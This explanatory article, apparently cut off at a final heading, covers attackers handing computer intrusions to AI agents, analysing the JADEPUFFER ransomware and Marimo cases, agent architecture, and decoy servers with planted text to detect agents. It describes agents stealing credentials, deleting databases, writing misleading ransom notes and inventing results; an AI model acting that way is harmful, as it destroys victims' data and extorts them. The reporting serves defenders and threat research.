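# AI agents used by attackers to run computer intrusions from start to finish

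## Intrusions, AI agents and the parts of a machine-learning system

A computer intrusion is a break-in to someone else's computers, usually to steal data, extort money or do damage. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and police have reported attackers who hand most or all of a break-in to an AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The agent chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next action. Some of these attacks also target AI systems, including the files that make up a trained model.

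Attackers vary in how much of an intrusion they hand over to AI agents. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the human operators, who set up the agents and gave them their goals, split the work into separate tasks, which the agents carried out with minimal human involvement. In July 2026 Michael Clark of the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that a language model drove from end to end (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Yet two months later Google's analysts still had not seen a fully autonomous attack of that kind, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On November 16, 2026 they announced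 one, which they believe is the first with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

These claims to be first are less contradictory than they seem. "End to end" means every stage from finding a target to theft or damage, but some writers still use the term when a human picks the target or approves a step, and others do not. Clark could not see what the operator had configured beforehand, and Google's analysts limited their claim to what they had observed themselves.

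### The stages of an intrusion

Many security analysts describe intrusions in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) says it is grounded in real-world observations and calls it a "common language" for defenders. Its main units are tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for acting, such as getting passwords, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For attacks on ordinary company networks, the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques. The table groups MITRE's tactics under plainer names.

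| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, Discovery | Learn about the target from outside and, later, map its systems from inside |
| Preparation | Resource Development | Get the servers, accounts and tools for the attack |
| First access | Initial Access, Execution | Get into the network and run malicious code there |
| Credential theft | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
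| Gaining permissions | Privilege Escalation | Move from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's |
| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement | Go from the first machine to others |
| Persistence | Persistence, Command and Control | Keep the foothold and stay in contact with it |
| Hiding | Stealth, Defense Impairment | Look like normal activity, or break the tools that would raise an alarm |
| Exfiltration | Collection, Exfiltration | Gather the valuable data and copy it out |
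| Destruction | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into the two that now cover hiding (*Updates*, 2026), so earlier reports use a slightly different list.

Clark's account of the JADEPUFFER attack covers most of the stages in the table. First access came through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, on a server open to the internet. The agent listed the machine's processes and network connections, searched it for passwords and keys, and copied Langflow's database. It scanned the internal network and found a file store that still had its default password and contained more keys. For persistence, it created a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes. It then logged in as administrator to a database on a separate production server, using a password whose origin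 Clark could not establish. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then whole databases, and left a ransom note. The exfiltration stage is doubtful, because a comment in the agent's code described the data as already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

An attacker rarely goes through the steps in the table only once. A password found on one machine may open the next, where the attacker has to look around and search for passwords again. Repeating these steps makes up much of the work.

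An ATT&CK label describes a behaviour, whether a person or an agent produced it, so a wide range of techniques is now a less reliable sign of an experienced attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of Anthropic's investigations in ATT&CK's terms and reports patterns that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or breadth of techniques measures how dangerous an attacker is. Clark draws a similar conclusion from the JADEPUFFER attack: "Tradecraft that once implied a capable human now implies a capable model." MITRE has started to adapt the catalogue. Its October update (*Updates*, 2026) added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

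### What an AI agent consists of

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions. An attacker's agent has the same parts as one that a company uses for legitimate work. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom lists the parts of a company's agent as a model, tools, outside data, memory and a planning routine, with goals and permissions that a human normally sets.

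Most people reach a commercial model over the internet, with an account and a secret key, and the company that runs it can keep a record of the exchange. Anyone with suitable hardware can instead download an open model and run it privately, which leaves no such record. According to Otto, the system behind the attack that Google reported in November used both kinds of model.

The instructions are ordinary text that gives the model its goal and rules. They can leave the model to choose the steps, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a goal, "minimise downtime for this server". An operator who wants a company's customer records can likewise give the model that goal without listing the steps.

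Tools are programs that the surrounding software runs for the model, such as a network scanner, a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request, and the software executes it and returns the output to the model as text. An agent's capabilities therefore depend heavily on its tools and permissions. During an intrusion, the agent gains more permissions as it steals passwords.

Memory is necessary because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and an intrusion may produce far more. The software stores findings outside the model and retrieves them when they are needed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a threat actor with suspected links to China that targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined Hexstrike, an agentic tool, with Graphiti, a memory system that stores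 facts as a network of connected items and tracks how they change. Because the agent had a lasting record of the target's exposed systems, it could switch between scanning tools based on its own reasoning.

The loop joins these parts. In the JADEPUFFER attack, the agent asked the file store for a list of its contents in one data format and got a reply in another. Working only from that reply, the agent read the new format correctly in its next action and continued. A fixed program would have needed code written in advance to handle that case.

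PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed, is a very small version of the arrangement. The program turns the phone's screen layout into text and sends it to one of Google's Gemini models, along with fixed rules and a goal. The model returns an action and a screen position, and the program performs the tap or swipe. Google's analysts think the developers meant the program for more than one task because the goal is separate from the rules.

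Larger systems have several agents, some of which can create sub-agents for parts of a job, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. An agentic framework is software that provides ready-made connections between models, tools, memory and task lists. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports recent intrusions in which attackers used such frameworks to automate most of the work. Agents can also save attackers a lot of time. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a large-scale theft of credentials that took less than six hours. The attackers had agents break into a cloud system, then design the operation and run it.

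### A small company's AI application

An imaginary company of forty people sells and repairs commercial ovens and has an AI assistant on its website. The company started with a language model that anyone can download and trained it further on several years of its own customer conversations, which are its training data. This further training, called fine-tuning, produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different moments in the training, and the finished weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Sometimes it produces only an adapter, a small file of changes that the company applies to the original model. All of these files are model artefacts.

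The company keeps them, along with its training data and backups, in an object store, a service that holds large files in named containers. Real companies do much the same. For example, the file store that the JADEPUFFER agent found held machine-learning files next to application data, backups and infrastructure records.

Repair manuals change too often for the company to retrain the model each time, so it stores them in a vector database. A program splits the manuals into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the database can find text relevant to a question by looking for the embeddings closest to the question's embedding.

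In this example, Langflow connects these parts. SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* describes it as an open-source framework for building applications and agent workflows on language models from any developer. Suppose a customer asks why an oven shows a certain fault code. Langflow gets an embedding for the question, queries the vector database and receives a few passages from the manual. It then looks up the customer's oven in the order database. It combines the question, the passages and the order record into a single text and sends it to a model, which may be the company's own or, for harder questions, a commercial one that charges by use. Langflow shows the customer the answer and saves the exchange in the object store for the next round of training.

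In this design, the other parts connect only through Langflow. The model, for example, cannot reach the manuals directly. Langflow therefore needs an address and a key or password for each part, and it keeps these service keys in its server's settings and in its own database. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that Langflow servers often hold keys to commercial models, cloud credentials, and connections to vector databases and object stores. Clark gives no count, and Sysdig sells protection for such servers, but the claim follows from Langflow's purpose, which is to connect such services.

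An attacker who gets into the orchestration tool has already done much of the reconnaissance and credential theft, because the tool's settings show how the system is laid out and contain the keys to its parts. If the oven company gave Langflow one key for the whole object store, that key also opens the training data and model artefacts, which the assistant doesn't need to answer questions. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agentic systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company documents and keys in one place. Attackers can also use stolen keys to commercial models to run agents at the victim's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking.

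After an attack, the company can rebuild its vector database if it still has the manuals, and it can retrain its model if it still has the conversations. Clark reports that training data is commonly stored on the same machine as the model, in which case one attack can remove both the model and the data needed to retrain it. The operator behind JADEPUFFER came back in July 2026 with a program designed to encrypt model files, vector indices and training data along with ordinary documents.

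### Five kinds of evidence

An intrusion run by an AI agent leaves traces in several places, and hardly any observer sees all of them. The operator's instructions are on the attacker's side, the model may run on an AI company's computers, and the damage is on the victim's computers. Most of those who publish reports on these intrusions also sell security products or AI models, so readers have more reason to check what each publisher could see.

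Monitored servers, including decoys that defenders set up for attackers to find, record every action that reaches them and exactly when it came, but not what happens on the attacker's side. For example, the ransom note in the JADEPUFFER attack gave a Bitcoin address that Bitcoin's technical documentation also uses as a sample. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator had supplied it, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions.

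An AI company's platform records show what customers asked a model to do and what the model replied. Guru and colleagues worked from investigations based on such records. The records don't cover activity outside the company's platform. In May 2026, for example, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Its analysts did not think the group had used Gemini, so they had to infer that some AI model had helped from the style of the code, which included long instructional comments and an invented severity score.

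In incident response, investigators called in by the victim of a break-in use the remaining logs and files to see what damage was done on a real network. From this kind of forensic data, Google's analysts found that attackers who had compromised AI software were trying to move from it into the wider network. Investigators have a harder time establishing afterwards whether an agent or a person issued a given command.

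Investigators who gain access to an attacker's server can see the tools, the settings and sometimes the stolen data. Google's November finding is based partly on such a server. Otto reports that comments in the code were in Russian and that victim data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A tool on a server is evidence of what its owner built, but showing that the owner used it requires further evidence, such as the victim data.

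Researchers can see everything in a controlled test because they choose the model, the goal and the target network, and can repeat the run. The UK's AI Security Institute builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest of them. These tests measure what a model can do under conditions the researchers set, but not how often criminals do the same.

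## How an AI agent differs from scripted malware

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began to spread over the internet, and within days it had encrypted files on more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries. Each copy scanned for other computers with a particular flaw in Windows, installed itself there, encrypted the files and displayed a ransom demand, all without anyone guiding it. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it.

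Attackers could run intrusions without a human at the keyboard long before they had language models. WannaCry spread on its own, but it could only follow the steps that its authors had written. Every copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. When the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, most new copies stopped before they did any damage. The program had no way to work out what had happened and try something else. An AI agent can do that, because it chooses its steps during the intrusion.

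### What decides the next step

In scripted malware, the author makes all the decisions before the program runs. The program can check which version of Windows it is on and pick one of several methods. Since the early 1990s, some viruses have also changed their own code with each copy so that antivirus software would not recognise them. The author writes the rules for both in advance. If something happens that the author didn't foresee, the program usually stops, repeats the failed step or carries on as if the step had worked.

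Other malware sends a request to a language model while it is running and uses the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group found an early example, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that puts other software on a victim's machine. Its author wanted it to evade antivirus software by getting new versions of its own code from Gemini, and one variant was meant to do so every hour. But the author had disabled a self-rewriting function, and Google's analysts concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device. Even in a finished version, the model would have changed how the code looked but not what it did.

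In 2025, the Russian government-backed group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in a live operation. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to write commands that collect documents and information about the computer. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the model also receives the results, which it would need to correct a failed command.

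PROMPTSPY, the Android program that operates a phone through Gemini, is closer to an agent, because it sends Gemini the contents of the current screen and Gemini chooses the next tap. The security company ESET discovered it. In early reports, Gemini had the narrow role of helping the malicious app pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, which kept it running. Phone makers arrange that list differently, so a fixed series of taps would work on only some phones. Much of PROMPTSPY is still ordinary scripted malware, with functions that don't need a model. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it can record and replay the victim's PIN or unlock pattern, and it covers the uninstall button with an invisible layer that intercepts the victim's taps.

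An agent that runs a whole intrusion starts with a goal. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes some frameworks adopted by attackers in which a human supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. These other agents look for exposed files and weaknesses, test the login system and, if the target blocks them, try again from another internet address.

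The attacker can do some of the planning instead of the model. In the credential theft that took less than six hours, the attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The agents handled errors without an operator, but the attacker had prepared playbooks for them on scanning and collecting credentials. Such a playbook is a plan in ordinary language that describes a general method, and the agent works out the details on each system.

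### Practical differences

| | Scripted malware | Malware that queries a model | Agent that plans the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The author writes every step | The author writes the sequence, and the model supplies some code or a decision | The model chooses steps towards a goal |
| Unexpected error | Usually stops, repeats the step or carries on regardless | Much the same, unless the program sends the error to the model | Reads the error and tries something else |
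| Variation between runs | None, or by fixed rules | The model's part varies | The whole route can vary |
| Speed | Very fast | Pauses for each request | Slower per step than a script, but faster than a person |
| Cost of another victim | Almost nothing | A few requests to a model | Many requests to a model |
| Dependence on a model provider | None | Loses some functions if the provider cuts it off | Stops, unless it can switch to another model |
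| Noise | Similar traces from every copy | The usual traces, plus traffic to the model | Often many failed attempts |
| Mistakes | The same bug in every copy | Code that doesn't work | False beliefs about the target or about its own success |

Variation matters most to malware analysts. They can work out what every copy of WannaCry will do by examining one. That is harder when a model writes part of the program on the victim's machine, as in PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype from New York University. If analysts capture an agent's instructions, they may find little more than the goal.

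An AI agent works faster than a human but slower than a script, because it has to wait for the model's reply before each action. It saves time when a step fails. The agent in the JADEPUFFER attack corrected a failed step in 31 seconds, whereas the author of a script would have had to notice the failure, rewrite the script and send it again.

The model's replies cost money, and attackers often make somebody else pay for them. APT28 probably used stolen API keys for PROMPTSTEAL's requests. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems there. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

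The need for a model also gives AI companies a way to interfere, and Google disabled accounts and other resources behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. Such measures have limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it. HONESTCUE, another experimental program, requests code from Gemini that downloads and starts a second piece of malware, and the group notes that this request would probably not look malicious out of context. QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials, uses AI tools that the victim already has to search for more of them. If an operator runs an open model on private hardware, no provider can cut off access.

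Agents tend to be noisy. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google's view that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. Not every part of an attack is noisy, though. SiliconANGLE reports that the traffic in the six-hour credential theft looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own internet addresses. Google's analysts also expect agents to become stealthier as the models improve.

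Models also invent results. PROMPTSPY's developers evidently expected this, because their instructions to Gemini include rules against it. On October 21, 2026, software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An agent can catch some bad code by running it and reading the error, but mistakes that cause no error are harder for it to detect. A comment in the JADEPUFFER agent's code mentions a backup of the victim's data, but Clark found no evidence of one. The comment could be such a mistake or a bluff.

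### How much the human still does

Reports of AI-run attacks cover very different amounts of human work. A rough scale has four levels:

1. The human asks a model for advice and carries out every step.
2. The agent carries out the steps, but the human approves each one.
3. The human sets the target and the goal, and reviews the results.
4. The human starts the system and does nothing more.

In early 2025, Google mostly saw attackers use AI for advice. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, they used models mainly to be more productive, for example to fix code or write deceptive emails in several languages. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one group with suspected links to China consulted Gemini about reconnaissance, deceptive emails, lateral movement and exfiltration, and about cloud systems it didn't know well. Even when AI helped with almost every stage, a person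 still had to carry out the attack.

An attacker may approve each step an agent takes, much as users of many legitimate coding assistants are asked to do before the assistant runs a command. This level of oversight is difficult to identify from outside, because an attacker who approves everything within a few seconds may leave the same traces on the victim's machines as one who leaves the agent unattended.

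The frameworks Kidwai describes are at the level where the human supplies a target and an objective. Public accounts suggest that the six-hour credential theft is at the same level. The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 is somewhere between this level and the previous one, because the operators divided the work into tasks themselves but did little while the agents carried them out.

The best candidate for a system that runs with nobody in charge is exploit_agent, which was behind the attack that Google announced in November 2026. Otto describes how it continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. A person still had to install it and give it keys to language models. The stolen data pointed to particular kinds of French website, so someone may also have chosen its victims.

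WannaCry belongs at the same level because it needed no human involvement after its release. The scale measures only how closely a human supervises the software, so a program can score very high without making any decisions. Comparing two attacks also requires knowing how many of the choices the software made.

### What reports mean by "end to end" and "autonomous"

Accounts of exploit_agent differ on how much of the attack ran without a human. Otto calls the attack end to end, with no human at any stage, but the statement Otto quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Those are the preparation and first-access stages of an intrusion. The attacker's server also held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that give remote control of a web server. Neither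 Otto nor Markovic quotes Google as saying that the agents ran those scripts, so a person may have taken over after the break-in.

Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article in The Hill, gives a different impression of what happened. It reports that the threat has reached what Google calls Stage 5, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The accounts are compatible if "no human" refers to finding the flaw and breaking in, and "at least one human" refers to the whole operation.

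"Autonomous" is used just as loosely. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group defined agentic AI as systems that can act with a high degree of autonomy and "without constant human oversight", which allows for occasional oversight. Its analysts had not yet seen attackers use such capabilities, although Anthropic had reported a case three months earlier. In May they used "autonomous" even for PROMPTSPY. In November Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted the company's own product for stopping them. Google benefits from a broad use of the word because it sells automated defence, though there is no reason to think that its analysts exaggerated what they found.

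### The objection that agents do nothing new

Agents mostly string together techniques that defenders have known about for years. Matthews quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers are still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The old advice to install updates, replace default passwords and protect keys is still sound, since an agent that relies on a known flaw fails against a machine that doesn't have it.

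Joining separate techniques into a complete intrusion takes hours of skilled labour. An attacker has to read the output of each scan, guess which stolen password opens which machine, repair tools that fail, and then start again on the next victim's network, which is different. This limited how many victims a small group could attack. WannaCry avoided this limit because all its targets had the same flaw and it did the same thing to each of them. An AI agent can avoid it even when the victims differ.

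Some evidence suggests that the savings are large. ITPro reports that the attacker in the six-hour credential theft worked at a scale and speed usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI.

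Speed can also make an old weakness more dangerous. A security update reveals where to look for the flaw it fixes, but somebody has to study the update and write an exploit, and companies have relied on that delay to install the update. If exploit_agent works as Google's analysts describe, it automates this job and shortens the delay, even though each part of the method is familiar.

The objection also does not fully hold for the techniques. The criminal group whose program Google described in May 2026 had found a previously unreported software flaw, and the analysts are highly confident that an AI model helped to find it. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom the software should trust, and it let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that conventional testing tools look for crashes and badly handled input, so they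 tend to miss such errors, which language models are good at spotting. It is unclear how often attackers find new flaws with AI's help. Google counted 22 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before the maker had a fix, in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025, but the count does not show how many of them AI helped to find.

It is harder to establish whether agents let unskilled people carry out intrusions than whether they save time. Google's analysts refer to a low barrier to entry, and Matthews reports their warning that the technology could make attacks accessible to criminals with little technical expertise. But criminals could buy ready-made tools before agents existed, so the barrier was already lower than it might seem. HONESTCUE is one of the few reported cases with much information about the developers' abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that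 they had limited technical sophistication and thought they were probably still testing the idea.

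## Intrusions recorded on decoy and monitored servers

Victims of break-ins seldom publish their logs, so much of the detailed public evidence about attackers' AI agents comes from servers that security companies monitor. In 2026, Sysdig described two intrusions on such servers. In May, an attacker got in through a programming tool called Marimo, and an agent copied a database. The first JADEPUFFER attack followed in June.

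### What a monitored server records

Monitoring software can record each command that reaches a server, when it arrived and what address it came from. It can also record which files an attacker opens and which other machines the attacker contacts from the server. On a company's working server, analysts have to separate the attacker's activity from that of employees and ordinary programs. A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost all activity on it is unauthorized.

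Most traffic to decoy servers is background noise. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins estimates that even an empty server would probably attract hundreds of thousands of automated attempts a day. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify the AI agents among such visitors. They planted text in an ordinary decoy that might change the behaviour of a language model but not of a script, and they timed visitors' responses. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible agents, or roughly one per million.

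Agents are probably more common now. In August 2026 Clark said that Sysdig was tracking over 100 attackers who used them, although most did little beyond exploiting a flaw and stealing credentials. These figures don't give a growth rate, because Reworr and Volkov counted visitors to one trial system, while Sysdig counts attackers across everything it monitors.

The record covers only the monitored machine and the traffic through it. If the attacker uses the machine to attack another company, analysts can see the traffic in both directions, but not what else happens on that company's network. Decoys also attract attackers who scan the internet for exposed software with known flaws, and reveal much less about those who choose a victim first and get in with a deceptive email.

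### The Marimo intrusion

On May 10, 2026, an attacker used a known flaw to enter a Marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, that was open to the internet. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes this as the first time Sysdig had captured an intrusion driven by an AI agent.

The attacker found two cloud credentials on the notebook's server and used them to fetch a login key from the cloud account's store of secrets. With that key, the attacker logged in to a gateway server, through which administrators reach an internal network, and from there copied the structure and full contents of an internal database.

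| Time since first connection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | The attacker connects to the notebook |
| 0 min 30 s | The search for credentials begins |
| 62 min 47 s | The attacker first uses a stolen credential on the cloud account |
| 63 min 8 s | The attacker requests the login key |
| 66 min 46 s | The first login to the gateway succeeds |
| 68 min 39 s | The last recorded command copies several database tables |

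Clark gives the total time as under an hour, but the times in the same report add up to almost 69 minutes. Clark also reports four minutes between the search for credentials and their first use. In the timeline, that gap is more than an hour, and four minutes passed between the first use of the cloud account and the login to the gateway.

Most of the evidence for an agent comes from the last 113 seconds, when the attacker ran eight short sessions on the gateway. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do", which would serve no purpose in a finished script. The commands also seemed designed to produce output for a program to read. They put separators between results, shortened long output and discarded error messages, which helps a model that can process only a limited amount of text. The attacker also repeatedly used something from one result,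 such as a database password in a file, in the next command. Clark acknowledges that a well-written script could have any one of these formatting habits, and that a script could also reuse its own output. The case for an agent depends on all of these signs appearing together in less than two minutes.

Clark also argues, less convincingly, that a model guessed the table name "credential" from general knowledge of applications like Langflow. The attacker copied a table with that name from a database that nothing on the gateway identified. Most of the tables the attacker requested resembled Langflow's, but Langflow has no table called "credential". However, eight seconds before copying the table, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables. If "credential" was on the list, the attacker didn't need to guess, and either an agent or a person could have picked it from there.

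The five timestamped commands in the report came between 8 and 22 seconds apart, which is slow for a script, very quick for a person who has to read each result, and about right for a language model. Clark describes the pace inconsistently, as one block every ten seconds and also as less than a second apart.

The evidence of an agent is much weaker for the first hour. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, which a person may well have done by hand. The intrusion ran from first access to exfiltration, but Clark presents good evidence of an agent only for the end. Clark also doesn't say whether the servers belonged to a Sysdig customer or were decoys, so the stolen database may have held nothing of value.

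### The first JADEPUFFER campaign

The JADEPUFFER attack did real damage. The attacker got in through a flaw in Langflow that let anyone run code on the server without logging in. Langflow's developers had already fixed the flaw, and the US government's cybersecurity agency had listed it as exploited since May 2025, more than a year before the attack.

Once inside, the agent searched simultaneously for what Clark lists as keys to commercial language models, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials, including those for Chinese providers. After reading its copy of Langflow's database, the agent deleted the files. In the file store, it went first to the containers whose names suggested infrastructure records or settings and opened the files that looked most likely to hold passwords.

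The attacker's main target was a production server elsewhere on the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores settings for other software and helps those programs find each other. The agent already had the database's administrator password. It tried to take over Nacos in several ways at once, including a login bypass that had been public since 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020. The key didn't work because the owner had replaced it, so the agent used its database access to create a Nacos administrator account instead.

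The agent then spent about eight minutes testing whether it could get out of the database and control the machine running it. Clark doesn't report that it succeeded. The agent removed its test data, wrote a marker to show that the job was finished, and went on to the extortion.

The agent encrypted all 1,342 of Nacos's configuration items and deleted the originals and their history. Its program generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the items even by paying. This is probably right, but an agent normally receives the output of the programs it runs, so the key may be in a log on the attacker's side, which Sysdig could not check.

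The ransom note was wrong on several points. It claimed that the attacker had also encrypted customer data and personal information, but Clark describes encryption only of the configuration items. It also named a stronger form of encryption than MySQL uses by default. Two minutes later the agent rewrote the note to include the exact number of items. It then deleted whole databases, including one of customer records, and explained in a comment that it was choosing those with the highest return. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in a podcast with Clark that the extortion part of the attack took about 30 minutes.

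### Evidence that an agent was acting

Sysdig has four lines of evidence that a language model ran the attack. They can be tested against two other explanations. The attacker might have written a script in advance, perhaps with AI, or a person might have pasted a chatbot's code into the server and the server's errors back into the chat. In both cases, a model could have written all the code without controlling the attack.

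The agent's programs were full of plain-language comments giving the reason for each action. People rarely explain code they intend to run only once, but language models do so by default, so the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code. Clark also treats them as a sign of autonomy, but that conclusion is too strong because the comments would look the same if a person had pasted the code in.

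The repaired login is better evidence, because Clark gives the time of each step. At 19:34:24 the agent created the new Nacos account. Twelve seconds later it tried to log in and failed, probably because a helper program had not run, which left the stored password blank. After another 12 seconds it tested two possible causes at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it deleted the account and recreated it by a different method. The next login worked.

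The agent also recovered from other, very different problems in the same session, and a script's author is unlikely to have prepared for all of them in advance. One quick recovery would prove little, because a script can include a second method for when the first fails. The agent switched formats when the file store replied in an unexpected one, and it stopped using the signing key when Nacos reported that the owner had changed it. When the database rejected a deletion because other records depended on the data, the agent's next program turned off that check, deleted the data and turned the check on again. This takes no great insight, since database administrators do it routinely.

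The corrections could have come from a person using a chatbot, who might manage one repair in 31 seconds. The volume of activity makes that less plausible. Clark counted more than 600 distinct programs, each with a clear purpose, in what the report calls a compressed window, but does not give the window's length. Six hundred programs in an hour would be one every six seconds, which nobody could paste by hand. Over an eight-hour day, they would be one every 48 seconds, which a person might manage.

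Planted text is a more direct test. Sysdig had put passages on the Langflow server that described the location of a file or service in ordinary sentences. Clark explains that analysts can encode such a passage or write it in a rare language, and that it has no fixed pattern for a script to extract. If the visitor then goes to that location, something has understood the text. The JADEPUFFER agent acted on the planted text in sessions that were weeks apart. A person could also decode and translate the text, so the strength of the test depends on how quickly the visitor responds. Clark publishes neither the text nor the response times. Publishing the text would let attackers tell their agents to ignore it, but outsiders cannot check this part of the evidence.

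The fourth line of evidence is the ransom note's Bitcoin address, which is the sample address in Bitcoin's documentation. The address is also in use. It has 737 transactions and has received about 46 bitcoin, all of which was quickly moved elsewhere. Clark leaves open whether the operator controls it or it belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send to the famous address. Even if a model produced the address, that would show only that the model drafted the note.

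The ransom notes from both JADEPUFFER attacks contain the same email address, which suggests that the operator supplied at least that address. Morin said in the podcast that the wallet was also identical in both notes, which would suggest that the operator had chosen it, but the second note, as Clark published it in July, contains no wallet address.

Together, the corrections and the planted text are strong evidence that a language model was reading results and choosing the next steps. They can't show whether a person was approving those steps, because someone could easily click to approve a step within 31 seconds.

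### The decoy and the victim

The Langflow server was very probably a decoy, or at least a machine under Sysdig's control, although Clark's first report doesn't call it a decoy. Sysdig was able to plant text on it. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail" (a sealed-off area of a computer), where Sysdig logged it. After Clark had published the first report, the attacker returned to the same server and got in through the same flaw. A company that had just read about an attack on its own server would be very unlikely to leave that flaw open. News reports generally treated the server as part of the victim's network. SecurityWeek, for example, wrote that the attacker had entered an organisation's Langflow.

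The victim was the owner of the production server, whom Sysdig has not named. Clark called it a "third-party server" in the podcast. The owner was probably a real business, because Clark blacked out parts of the server's database names, and there would be little reason to do that for a second decoy.

The two machines apparently had nothing to do with each other. The agent used Sysdig's server to attack a stranger's database over the internet, whereas in ordinary lateral movement an attacker moves through one organisation's network. This also helps to explain why Clark never saw the agent find the database password, since a decoy would have no reason to contain the real password to somebody else's server.

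The password doesn't appear in the captured data, so it must have come from somewhere else, and Clark's own report lists its origin as unknown. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, its absence indicates that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* also reports that a human found the initial credentials. This is a reasonable inference, but an agent could also have stolen the password in an earlier session that Sysdig didn't record.

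Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it is also unclear how much of the plan came from the model. The operator may have named the production server and asked for a ransom, or may have listed every stage from the first search to the ransom note. CyberScoop reports evidence that the attack used several models, but the detail it gives is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. The agent was trying to steal those keys, among other things, so they don't identify the model that ran it.

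Sysdig's statements about stolen data are not fully consistent. Clark told CyberScoop that the operator had provided a "staging server used for the stolen data". In Clark's report, that server's address appears only in the agent's unconfirmed comment about a backup. The deletion is better documented than the theft because the deletion commands passed through a machine that Sysdig was recording. The victim has not published an account of the damage.

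### Criticism of the "first agentic ransomware" claim

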